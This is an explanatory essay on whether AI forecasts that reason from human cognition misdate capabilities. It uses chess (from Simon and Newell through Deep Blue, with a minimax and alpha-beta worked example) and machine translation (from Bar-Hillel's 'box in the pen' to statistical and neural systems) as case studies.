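# Do forecasts that assume human-like mechanisms misjudge when AI capabilities arrive?

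## The question and the assumptions behind it

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often ask what a person needs for a task, judge how far machines are from having it, and use that to predict when machines will do the task. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reasoned this way about chess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He expected that a program that could beat anyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote after an earlier match, points out that Deep Blue could not answer "What is checkmate?"

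That was one mistake about one game. The wider question is whether forecasts of this sort err systematically, so that someone who knew the forecaster's reasoning could have predicted the direction or size of the error.

A human-anchored forecast dates a machine ability by what humans need, or find hard, when they do the same task. Such a forecast may fail because the machine may use a different mechanism, meaning a different internal process for producing the result. Brian Hayes's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) compares two checkers programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM began his in the early 1950s. He explained its play in terms of goals and subgoals, and it learned from its own wins and losses, much as a person does. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta started Chinook in 1989 and did not try to imitate human strategy. By 1994, when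 Chinook took the world title by forfeit from an ailing champion, it searched at least 19 moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) and looked up the outcome of any position with eight or fewer pieces in a table of about 444 billion positions. A forecaster in 1960 who dated machine mastery of checkers by when programs would acquire a master's strategic sense would have been tracking an ability that Chinook didn't need.

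### Four assumptions

A human-anchored forecast can rest on any of four assumptions, and often on more than one.

The difficulty assumption is the belief that tasks that are hard for people will be hard for machines, and that tasks that are easy for people will be easy for machines. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, relied on the second part in 2016 when he suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, counts the assumption among four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. She cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it is very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's explanation was that the senses and movement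 evolved over a very long time, and that people use them without noticing the work involved. If so, the effort a person feels is a poor guide to how much processing a task takes.

The prerequisite assumption is that a machine cannot do a task unless it also has some other human ability, such as common sense or general intelligence. Hofstadter's view of chess is the standard example.

The brain-compute assumption is that human-level AI will need an amount of computation that can be estimated from the brain or from evolution. Forecasters rely on it when they estimate how many operations a brain performs each second, then predict human-level AI for the year when a computer that fast becomes affordable. Forecasts have tied dates to machine size since the field began. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that in 1950 Alan Turing gave both a year (2000)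 and a memory size (10⁹ binary digits) for a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. By 1956, the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, who gave the field its name, already thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs, though they allowed that their computers might be too small to simulate the brain's higher functions.

The final assumption, the transfer assumption, is that a machine that does one task well also has the other abilities of a person who can do it. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, describes an image-labelling system that correctly reports a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could say that could also point to the baby, pick it up, and tell a real baby from a collage of baby parts, but the 2015 system could do none of these things.

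The prerequisite and transfer assumptions are closer than they look. Suppose that mastery of chess requires general intelligence. Before the machine exists, a forecaster reasons that general intelligence is far off, so mastery of chess is far off too. Once the machine has won, the same premise leads an observer to conclude that it must have general intelligence. One false belief can thus make a person too slow to expect an ability and too impressed when it comes. (The transfer assumption is the looser of the two, since it can rest on nothing more than the fact that certain abilities usually go together in people.)

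### Whether people really reason this way

Experiments suggest that they do, up to a point. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. They gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5, an early large language model. (Such a model is a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable values, that its makers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems.) ChatGPT got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem did not correlate with how hard people found it. Neither the assumption that problems hard for people are hard for machines, nor the reverse assumption that they are easy for machines, would have identified the problems it failed.

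Dreyfuss and Raux paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected less success on problems that humans find harder. Expected success fell about half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for a person (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65), so people allowed for some difference between the two, but not nearly enough. Participants also lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one.

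In a further experiment, each participant chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and saw the outcome each time. The AI was much better on the problems people find hard (66% correct, against 23% for humans) and somewhat worse on the easy ones (66% against 78%), so the best policy was to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to the human. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a black box.

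How far people carry a judgement from one task to another depends on the tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people a model's answer to one question and asked whether it changed how well they expected the model to answer another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, it didn't. When it did, the researchers could partly predict the change from the questions' wording. Where mistakes had serious consequences, people were overconfident about the largest models in particular. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found broader transfer in a trivia quiz, where participants expected an AI's scores to vary less from topic to topic than another person's.

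All of this concerns members of the public judging existing systems. It makes it plausible that people habitually make the difficulty and transfer assumptions, but it doesn't show whether experts who put dates on future systems do the same, or whether their dates are less accurate as a result.

### Wrong about the date, or wrong about the rest

People tend to confuse two criticisms of Hofstadter's forecast. One is about timing, since a champion chess program could arrive before general intelligence. The other is about what the program would be like. A forecaster can make either mistake without the other. Someone in 1990 could have extended the trend in computer chess ratings and correctly predicted a win in 1997, but wrongly added that the winning machine would also write good criticism. Someone else could have correctly predicted that the winner would be a calculating device with no other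 talents, but missed the date by more than four decades by saying that no machine would win before 2040.

The distinction matters for reading current news. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. A week earlier, forecasters had still put the result at 2035, about nine years too late, according to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), addresses what the proof implies about AI more broadly. Marcus argues that it does not mean artificial general intelligence has arrived, since Alpöge had to guide the work for months. Both men can be right, because the 2035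 date was wrong either way, and that error does not show that Claude can do whatever else a great mathematician can do.

### Performance and competence

To say what else a system can do, we need to distinguish its performance from its competence, as psychologists and linguists have done since Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965. Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability that the test is supposed to show. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms without assuming that the system is human-like. It defines performance as how closely behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

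A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student who panics can perform badly. Language models can also perform badly on a test despite having the competence it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank, who tested whether models track grammar in two ways. They asked a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they checked which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Models often did better on the probability check, which doesn't require the extra task of answering a question about grammar.

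Brooks would judge a chess program differently from Millière and Rathkopf. He holds that computers outperform every human at chess but have "nowhere near human level competence" at it, because they cannot explain why a type of move is good or teach a pupil. Millière and Rathkopf warn against a bias they call mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to treat any method unlike the human one as proof that the competence is not real. In their example, a lookup table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, but a network that has learned a general procedure for adding is, even if no human adds that way. By that standard, a program that finds winning moves in positions nobody has ever seen is competent at winning chess games, even though it cannot teach. Much of the dispute is over which ability "chess" refers to, so forecasters should specify the ability before predicting when AI will have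 it.

### "AI-complete"

Programmers half-jokingly call a problem AI-complete if solving it requires a machine with human-level intelligence, which is the strongest form of the prerequisite assumption. The 1993 text of *AI-complete*, an entry in the long-running glossary of programmers' slang called the Jargon File, gives two examples, seeing as well as a human and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human. According to the entry, all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the problems seem to require. The 2003 text of *AI-complete* repeats the examples and the verdict, with the year changed.

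The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. One can efficiently translate every problem in a certain large class into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for the whole class. Nobody has proved anything comparable about vision or language, so calling such a task AI-complete expresses a possibly false belief about what it requires.

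When a machine solves such a task, people tend to withdraw the label. Julian Togelius (2020), in *A very short history of some times we solved AI*, gives a sarcastic list of occasions on which a program did something that supposedly required real intelligence. The list runs from Logic Theorist, which in 1956 proved 38 of the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, to the language model GPT-3. Each time, people concluded that the task had not needed intelligence after all, and picked another. Togelius does not much mind this, because each round teaches something about the task. In a more recent example, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and deny that the AI proofs meet this definition. That may be a sound view of what proofs are for, but people who forecast when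 a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis cannot adopt this definition afterwards to improve their score.

Revising the label after an AI succeeds can teach us about the task, but it is a bad way to grade forecasts. If every success is taken to show that the task was never a real test, no claim that a task "needs general intelligence" can ever fail. The fair way to grade a forecast is by what the forecaster meant by the task and the prerequisite when making the claim.

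### What "systematic" means, and what would count as evidence

The errors of human-anchored forecasts are systematic only if they lean in one direction or are larger than the errors of other methods on the same questions. If the error is the forecast year minus the actual year, a positive error means the forecast was too late. Three human-anchored forecasts with errors of +20, −15 and −5 years have an average error of zero, so they don't lean in either direction, but the average size of their errors, ignoring the sign, is about 13 years. If extending past trends had missed the same three dates by 5 years each, the human-anchored method would be worse.

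An average can also hide systematic errors in opposite directions. Forecasters who wait for a supposed prerequisite should tend to predict too late a date if machines can manage without it. Assuming that tasks easy for people are easy for machines should produce forecasts that are too early when the ease comes only from human evolution. These errors may cancel in a combined average, even though an outsider could have predicted the direction of each. Assuming a prerequisite can also make a forecast too early, if the forecaster expects the prerequisite itself too soon. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do.

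Many published forecasts are medians. The median is the middle answer, so half the respondents named an earlier date and half a later one. In surveys from 2016 and 2018 that Mitchell cites, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2060. Someone who gives even odds by 2050 also thinks there is some chance by 2030. One early arrival therefore does not prove such a forecaster wrong, but a long run of arrivals would do so if nearly all of them came before the even-odds date.

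A missed forecast supports the thesis only if the forecaster's reasoning is on record. The 2035 date for the Riemann hypothesis is a miss, but we can't tell from the date alone whether the forecasters were considering how hard the problem is for people or extending the trend of earlier AI results. The best evidence would be forecasts that named in advance something humans need for a task, were followed by machines that did the task without it, and erred in the direction the assumption predicts. It would count against the thesis if those prerequisites turned out to be necessary, or if forecasters who reasoned from human abilities did about as well as everyone else. It is quite possible that no method can reliably date inventions decades ahead, and that these forecasts are wrong for that reason rather than because they assumed human-like mechanisms.

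Selection is also a problem. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says that before the Riemann proof, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. He says this problem was different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. Failed forecasts need the same scrutiny. Hofstadter's remark about chess is famous because it failed, and few people remember dull forecasts that were about right. Famous misses can show how an assumption leads to a wrong date, but measuring how often that happens requires forecasts collected before the outcomes were known.

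## Chess: from imitating masters to searching positions

Forecasts about computer chess include famous misses and a set of predictions that people wrote down before anyone knew the outcome. They can be checked against a clear date, 11 May 1997, when Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

### Forecasts from 1957 to 1989

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Simon had delivered the text as a speech in Pittsburgh in November 1957. According to extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they had a new theory of heuristics, the rules of thumb people use when they have no exact procedure, and argued that computers could now simulate them. They conceded that successful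 examples were "still very few". So they expected the champion program to play by something like the human method, and expected to have that method soon. One chess expert who had read their articles on an actual chess program laughed at the forecast because "I knew too much about chess", according to recollections in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

David Levy, an International Master (the rank below grandmaster), made the best-known bet on the other side. In *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), he recalls offering to bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy £500 that McCarthy was wrong about computer chess. Their host, Donald Michie, took half the bet. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and until 1977 he thought no program was good enough to be worth playing. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the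 program Chess 4.7.

That ten-year forecast was sound, and to make it Levy only had to judge that the programs of the day were weak. His longer-range view was much worse. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him from about 1973, when he doubted that a program would become an International Master before 2000 and thought that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. The difficulty assumption best fits this error, since a title that takes people years of study looked just as remote for a machine. By 1979 he was sure that a computer would become champion.

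Hofstadter's speculation about chess dates from the same year and rests on the prerequisite assumption. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system", that is, to step back from a task and think about the task itself. He thought a program with that ability could not be confined to chess. He did not say when such a program might arrive.

In 1984, a panel at a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery still could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. The panel's disagreement can't be traced to a single assumption, but Kasparov later stated his own. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, quotes him in 1989 saying that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people,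 which he called impossible. He had already been wrong about whether a computer could soon defeat a grandmaster. When a journalist asked him in January 1988 whether this would happen before 2000, he answered "No way", but a computer did it ten months later.

### Shannon's two designs

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described the method that eventually won. Shannon reasoned that perfect play is out of reach because a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A program therefore has to stop searching early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's sample formula for this estimate, called an evaluation function, counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each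 available move.

He then described two ways to search. A type A program examines every line of play to a fixed depth. A type B program examines only promising lines and follows each one until no captures or checks are pending.

Shannon thought type A programs would be slow and weak. Examining every line three moves ahead for each side meant about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes a move even at a million evaluations per second. Masters examined far fewer positions. In one experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a master thinking aloud about a position considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all. Shannon did warn against designing the program "in our own image", and wanted it to calculate far more than a person does. But he still expected its strength to come from carefully selecting which lines to examine.

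The first programs gave him some support. According to UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a type A program at Los Alamos took 12 minutes to search four half-moves ahead on a simplified six-by-six board. A type B program on a faster IBM machine searched to the same depth on a full board in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur.

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes an "emulation camp", which wanted computers to play as humans do, and an "engineering camp", which did not care whether they did. The engineers took over in the 1970s, when it became clear that each extra ply (half-move) of search depth added about 200 points to a program's rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75%. Selective programs also had a weakness. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, if the selector discards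 a move that looks bad but wins, the program misses the win. A type A program can't make that mistake within its search depth, but it needed a way to search everything with less computation.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Both designs choose a move by a rule called minimax. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, with higher numbers better for White. The scores below are made up, except for the three minimums, which come from Shannon's example.

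| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | +3, −7, +2 | −7 |
| C | −6, +5, 0 | −6 |

Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest score among Black's replies to it. White plays A because its lowest score, +1, is the highest of these. A deeper search repeats these two steps, working back from the last ply to the first.

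Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer while scoring fewer positions. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White at least +1. The first reply to B scores +3, so B could still beat A, but the second scores −7. Black could choose that reply, so B can't be worth more than −7, and the program skips the third. The first reply to C scores −6, which is already below +1, so the program skips the other two. It has scored six positions instead of nine, and no value in the three it skipped could have changed the choice.

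The saving depends on the order. If the program starts with C, then B and then A, it has to score eight positions. With the best possible ordering, each ply multiplies the number of positions by about the square root of the number of legal moves. Hsu and colleagues put the growth at 38 times per ply without pruning and six times with it, which is close to that ideal. Over six plies, that gives about three billion positions without pruning and about 47,000 with it. Shannon did not have this method in 1950. In *The Last Human Champion?*, Chabris writes that Shannon's analysis failed to anticipate such tricks and the explosive growth in computer speed.

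### Deep Blue

Deep Blue came out of a graduate-student project at Carnegie Mellon University. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed a chip that generated chess moves, and he and three other students used it to build Deep Thought, which by August 1988 examined 750,000 positions a second. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, says that one original aim was to see what would happen if a machine in the class of Belle, a master-level chess computer from Bell Labs, were made a thousand times faster.

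Most of the team moved to IBM. The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips spread over a 30-node supercomputer, and it examined about 200 million positions a second. Each chip could generate moves, run an alpha-beta search and score the positions it reached.

The search was no longer pure type A. Hsu had noticed that long forced sequences often decided games, so the team added a rule called singular extension. When the program found only one good reply, it searched that line deeper. In one game this let an earlier machine announce a mate 19 moves ahead. The rule used the search's own results to choose which lines to extend, rather than a master's sense of which moves look promising.

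Human knowledge entered mainly through the evaluation function. Deep Thought's had about 120 adjustable parameters for features such as pawn structure, control of the centre and rooks on open files. The team set them partly by looking for the values that best reproduced the masters' moves in 900 games. Their slides on Deep Blue for the Hot Chips engineering conference list a broader aim of including every evaluation term from chess books, plus new terms for every known weakness of computers.

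Kasparov beat the first version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, when it searched about 100 million positions a second. He lost the rematch 3½–2½. At that point Deep Blue still lacked nearly everything else on his 1989 list.

### How the forecasts did

In 1989 Levy and Monty Newborn asked 43 computer scientists and strong players at the world computer championship when a program would beat the world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion among chess programmers and players, reports the answers and adds new ones. The table lists some of these answers alongside other forecasts that gave a date. A minus sign means the predicted date was too early.

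| Forecast | Basis | Date given | Error in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Simulating human heuristics | By 1967 | −30 |
| Levy, 1986 | Trend in program ratings, 1967–1985 | 1994 | −3 |
| Median of the 43, 1989 | Mixed | About 2000 | +3 |
| Levy, 1989 | Personal estimate | 2014 | +17 |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | Search speed and rating | Perhaps 1992 | −5 |
| Robert Hyatt, 1993 | Programs lack positional judgement | 2010–2020 | +13 to +23 |

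Some forecasters who reasoned from how people play chess predicted success too early, and others too late. Simon and Newell thought researchers had nearly worked out the human method, while Hyatt, who wrote the former champion program Cray Blitz, thought they were a long way from it. In 1989 he had predicted 2000, but he chose a later date after puzzling for years over a single feature, the isolated passed pawn. Such a pawn can win or lose a game. Hyatt could usually tell which it would do, but his program couldn't search deep enough to find out. He concluded that Kasparov would survive the tactics and win on judgement.

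It would be unfair to compare Simon and Newell directly with the people who extended trends, because those people were forecasting thirty years later and had a much shorter period to predict. In 1957 there was hardly a trend to extend. It is fairer to compare forecasts made at about the same time, and Levy produced two, three years apart. The first, from his graph, was 1994, which turned out to be much closer than the 2014 he later gave on his own judgement.

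Hofstadter probably also had a trend he could extrapolate. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, puts the best program of 1956 at a rating of 800, and the Northwestern University programs passed 2000 in 1979. A straight line through those points reaches 2700, roughly world-champion level, in about 1992. The figure of 800 is a later reconstruction, so nobody in 1979 would have drawn quite this line. Later progress was also fairly steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of ordinary progress.

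The extrapolations were less exact than their dates suggest. Hsu's team planned a machine a thousand times faster than Deep Thought. Each extra ply takes six times the work, so the new machine would search nearly four plies deeper. At 200 points a ply, that added almost 800 points and gave a predicted rating of 3400, some 500 above Kasparov's record. The date slipped because, as Chabris reports, a team of three could not build the machine by 1992. The predicted rating was also too high. Even at the 200 million positions a second that Deep Blue reached, the same rule gives about 3200. A player rated that far above Kasparov should have scored well over 75% against him, but the machine scored 5½ out of 12 across the two matches. Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle in the early 1980s had already suggested that each extra ply adds less as programs get stronger. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross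 the human performance range in chess* puts the year when the best program's rating passed the best human's at 2006. By that stricter standard, Levy's graph was 12 years early and his personal estimate only eight years late.

The 1989 survey fits poorly with the view that experts forecast badly because they think about humans. Its median forecast was off by three years, as accurate as the best trend forecast, although several of the 43 informed respondents were far off. Nobody knows how many of them were extending trends themselves.

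### Knowledge or speed

Simon returned to the subject after the 1997 match in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), which explains the result differently in two separate pieces. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had expected Kasparov to win easily, credited "brute calculating ability". Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata thought most of Deep Blue's improvement since 1996 came from chess knowledge.

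Simon and Munakata calculate that Deep Blue's doubling in speed over a year added less than half a ply to its search depth, since each ply multiplied the work by four or five even with pruning and selective extensions. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters watching saw a qualitative change, especially in how the machine adapted to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata attribute this to a large library of openings, better scoring of positions, and weights that changed with the pattern of pieces, so that a bishop might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than another.

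This is a plausible account of that one year. The conference slides call chip speed "secondary", and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who coached the machine, said after the 1996 match that the team had only begun to teach it chess. But there may be little improvement to explain. The machine's score rose from 2 points out of 6 to 3½, partly because of Kasparov's mistakes. He resigned the second game in a position that others soon showed he could have drawn, and a draw would have made the final score 3–3. In the last game he played his opening moves in the wrong order.

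It is a much weaker account of the forty years before. Moravec lists several factors, including stored openings and better scoring, but gives most weight to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of lines that machines could explore. The clearest case is Deep Thought, which played at grandmaster level even though its makers admitted that its evaluation function was worse than those of the top commercial chess machines.

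So Hyatt was right that knowledge mattered but misjudged how much of it a fast machine would need. Simon and Munakata don't support the 1957 forecast either, since they describe Deep Blue's basic strategy as one "not meant to imitate a human". They did expect pattern recognition to gradually replace brute search in other hard tasks, and AlphaGo later combined the two in Go.

### What Hofstadter said afterwards

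After the 1996 match, Davis argued that Hofstadter had been right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won, he said, by stepping outside the game, working out where the machine was weak and steering play towards those weaknesses, which is the ability Hofstadter had said real intelligence needs. That argument was tenable until 1997, when Kasparov tried the same approach again. In the second game he offered a pawn, expecting the computer to take it as computers usually did, but it declined and kept up its attack. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable than one who can't. That may well be true, but it is a claim about abilities other than winning at chess.

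Hofstadter himself gave up the premise. In February 1996 he said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, since one can bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping wings. In 2007 he said that he would not have predicted the champion's defeat by such a "boring" kind of program. Later he was mostly interested in whether the result taught anybody about minds, and he thought it hadn't. Chance and Necessity (2014), a blog, quotes him from a magazine profile: "Deep Blue plays very good chess--so what?"

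That last complaint has no bearing on the forecast, though it is reasonable from someone who studies human thought. The 1996 interview is more relevant because there he moved the requirement to a different task. He said chess had turned out to be merely intellectual, while music and literature needed a soul.

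## Translation and pronoun puzzles: language tasks thought to need world knowledge

Nineteen years before Hofstadter speculated about chess, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel based an argument on the prerequisite assumption. He held that no machine could translate as well as a person without human help, because translation requires knowledge of the world.

In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) recalls that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, many of whom thought a working system was very close.

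### The box in the pen

In an earlier article, *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), Bar-Hillel listed what a good translator of a novel needs, including imagination and some knowledge of the author's life. A sceptic could reply that most texts aren't novels. In his 1960 appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel made his argument with a single sentence that a child could follow.

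Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out what "pen" means in "The box was in the pen," when the sentence comes after a boy called John has looked for his toy box and found it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator has to decide which, since few other languages use one word for both. Readers choose the playpen without noticing that they have chosen.

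His explanation was that readers know roughly how big these things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and the story never mentions this. The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed in 1949 that a machine could settle a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, and that Weaver had no grounds for extending it to machines. A program that takes "pen" to be a writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

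When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why one couldn't just give the machine the knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts because they can infer new ones. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than ten and so on, without having stored any of these facts. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

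He conceded that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they turned up sometimes, a machine could match a qualified translator only if a human editor checked its work.

Bar-Hillel assumed that choosing the right meaning takes knowledge of the world and an ability to reason with it. His forecast also required him to assume that machines would never have that knowledge, which he believed because he imagined people having to supply it.

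He gave two different answers about how long this would last. In the appendix he ruled out fully automatic high-quality translation for the "foreseeable future", while in the main text he called it unattainable "altogether". He also doubted in the main text that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever translate well consistently. That leaves room for machines that can learn, an exception he did little with. He did not expect such learning to come from statistics, though, because he thought a machine should never choose a translation just because it is the most frequent one.

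Bar-Hillel reasoned from what human readers need, and his 1960 forecast was better for the next few decades than those of his rivals. One rival, Erwin Reifler, who led the translation group at the University of Washington, believed in 1957 that researchers would soon solve the remaining linguistic problems for several important languages.

### Translation by probability

Around 1990 a group at IBM that included Peter Brown and Robert Mercer tried the statistical approach in earnest. To translate a source sentence *s*, their program looked for the target sentence *t* that is most probable given *s*. By Bayes' rule, this is the sentence that maximises

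P(*t*) × P(*s* | *t*).

(The full rule also divides by P(*s*), but that is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice.) P(*t*) is the probability of *t* as a sentence of the target language, which the program estimated from text in that language alone. P(*s* | *t*) is the probability that a translator would render *t* as *s*. The group estimated this from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The program repeatedly estimated which words in a pair of sentences corresponded, counted the matches, and used the counts to improve its estimates.

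Suppose such a program has to translate Bar-Hillel's sentence into French. French uses *stylo* for a writing pen and *parc*, which also means "park", for a playpen. The probabilities below are made up.

| French candidate | P(*t*) | Probability of the English given the French | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| La boîte était dans le stylo | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| La boîte était dans le parc | 100 × 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 10 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

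Translators often use "pen" for *stylo* and rarely for *parc*, so the third column favours the writing tool. But *dans le parc* is far more common in French writing than *dans le stylo*, and this outweighs the difference. The program therefore gives the right answer without any information about the size of boxes.

It is also partly lucky, since most of those *parcs* are public parks. IBM's early models of the target language predicted each word from only the one or two words before it, so with the same numbers the program would also choose *parc* for "The ink was in the pen". Bar-Hillel had anticipated this kind of mistake with his inkstand example.

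From about 2014, researchers replaced the separate tables of probabilities with a single neural network. The network converts the source words into lists of numbers and then produces the translation one word at a time. It gives every possible next word a probability that depends on the whole source text and the words already produced, so "ink" or "toy box" can now affect the choice between *stylo* and *parc*. Words used in similar ways get similar lists of numbers, so what the network has learned from sentences about cots can carry over to a sentence about playpens without anyone having to write these facts into an encyclopedia.

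Large language models do this with much more text, most of which isn't translated from anything. By 2025 most teams in WMT, the main annual translation contest, were using them. Some current systems work nothing like a human translator. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produces a pool of candidate translations for each passage, has language models compare them in pairs, and picks the winner by a round-robin vote.

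### Whether machines now translate as well as people

Bar-Hillel's standard was the work of an average qualified translator, mistakes included. The 2025 contest came close to testing machines against that standard. The organisers chose texts they expected to be hard and had professional annotators judge the results. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine ranked above it. The best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the other machines in 14 pairs.

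So the word "altogether" was wrong, and that became clear within 65 years at most. It is harder to measure how far machines have come. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), which covers 70 language pairs as well as data from the 2025 contest, found that neither human nor machine raters were reliable in most settings.

Translation systems still mistranslate some sentences like Bar-Hillel's. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 items that leading systems get wrong. Contributors could submit an item only if at least eight of ten systems failed on it and a human translation passed. One item is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech as *sestry*, a word for female nurses. Human readers know that holders of a men's record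 are men, just as they know that toy boxes don't fit in writing pens.

The best of the 29 models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 40% of a text-only selection of 911 items. Because contributors looked for failures, this figure doesn't measure how often such mistakes occur in ordinary text. A smaller experiment gives some evidence of how noticeable they are. Bilingual annotators scored some of these translations out of 100, first without knowing what each item was meant to test. They gave the human translations 81 and Gemini's 77. After they had read what to check, the scores were 91 and 68, so they had either overlooked many of the errors or thought them minor. Bar-Hillel worried about this in 1960, when he warned that smooth machine output would be bad translation in a "soothing disguise".

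### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Pronouns can raise the same problem as "pen". English uses "it" for both a trophy and a suitcase, but the French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine, so a translator has to know which one the pronoun refers to.

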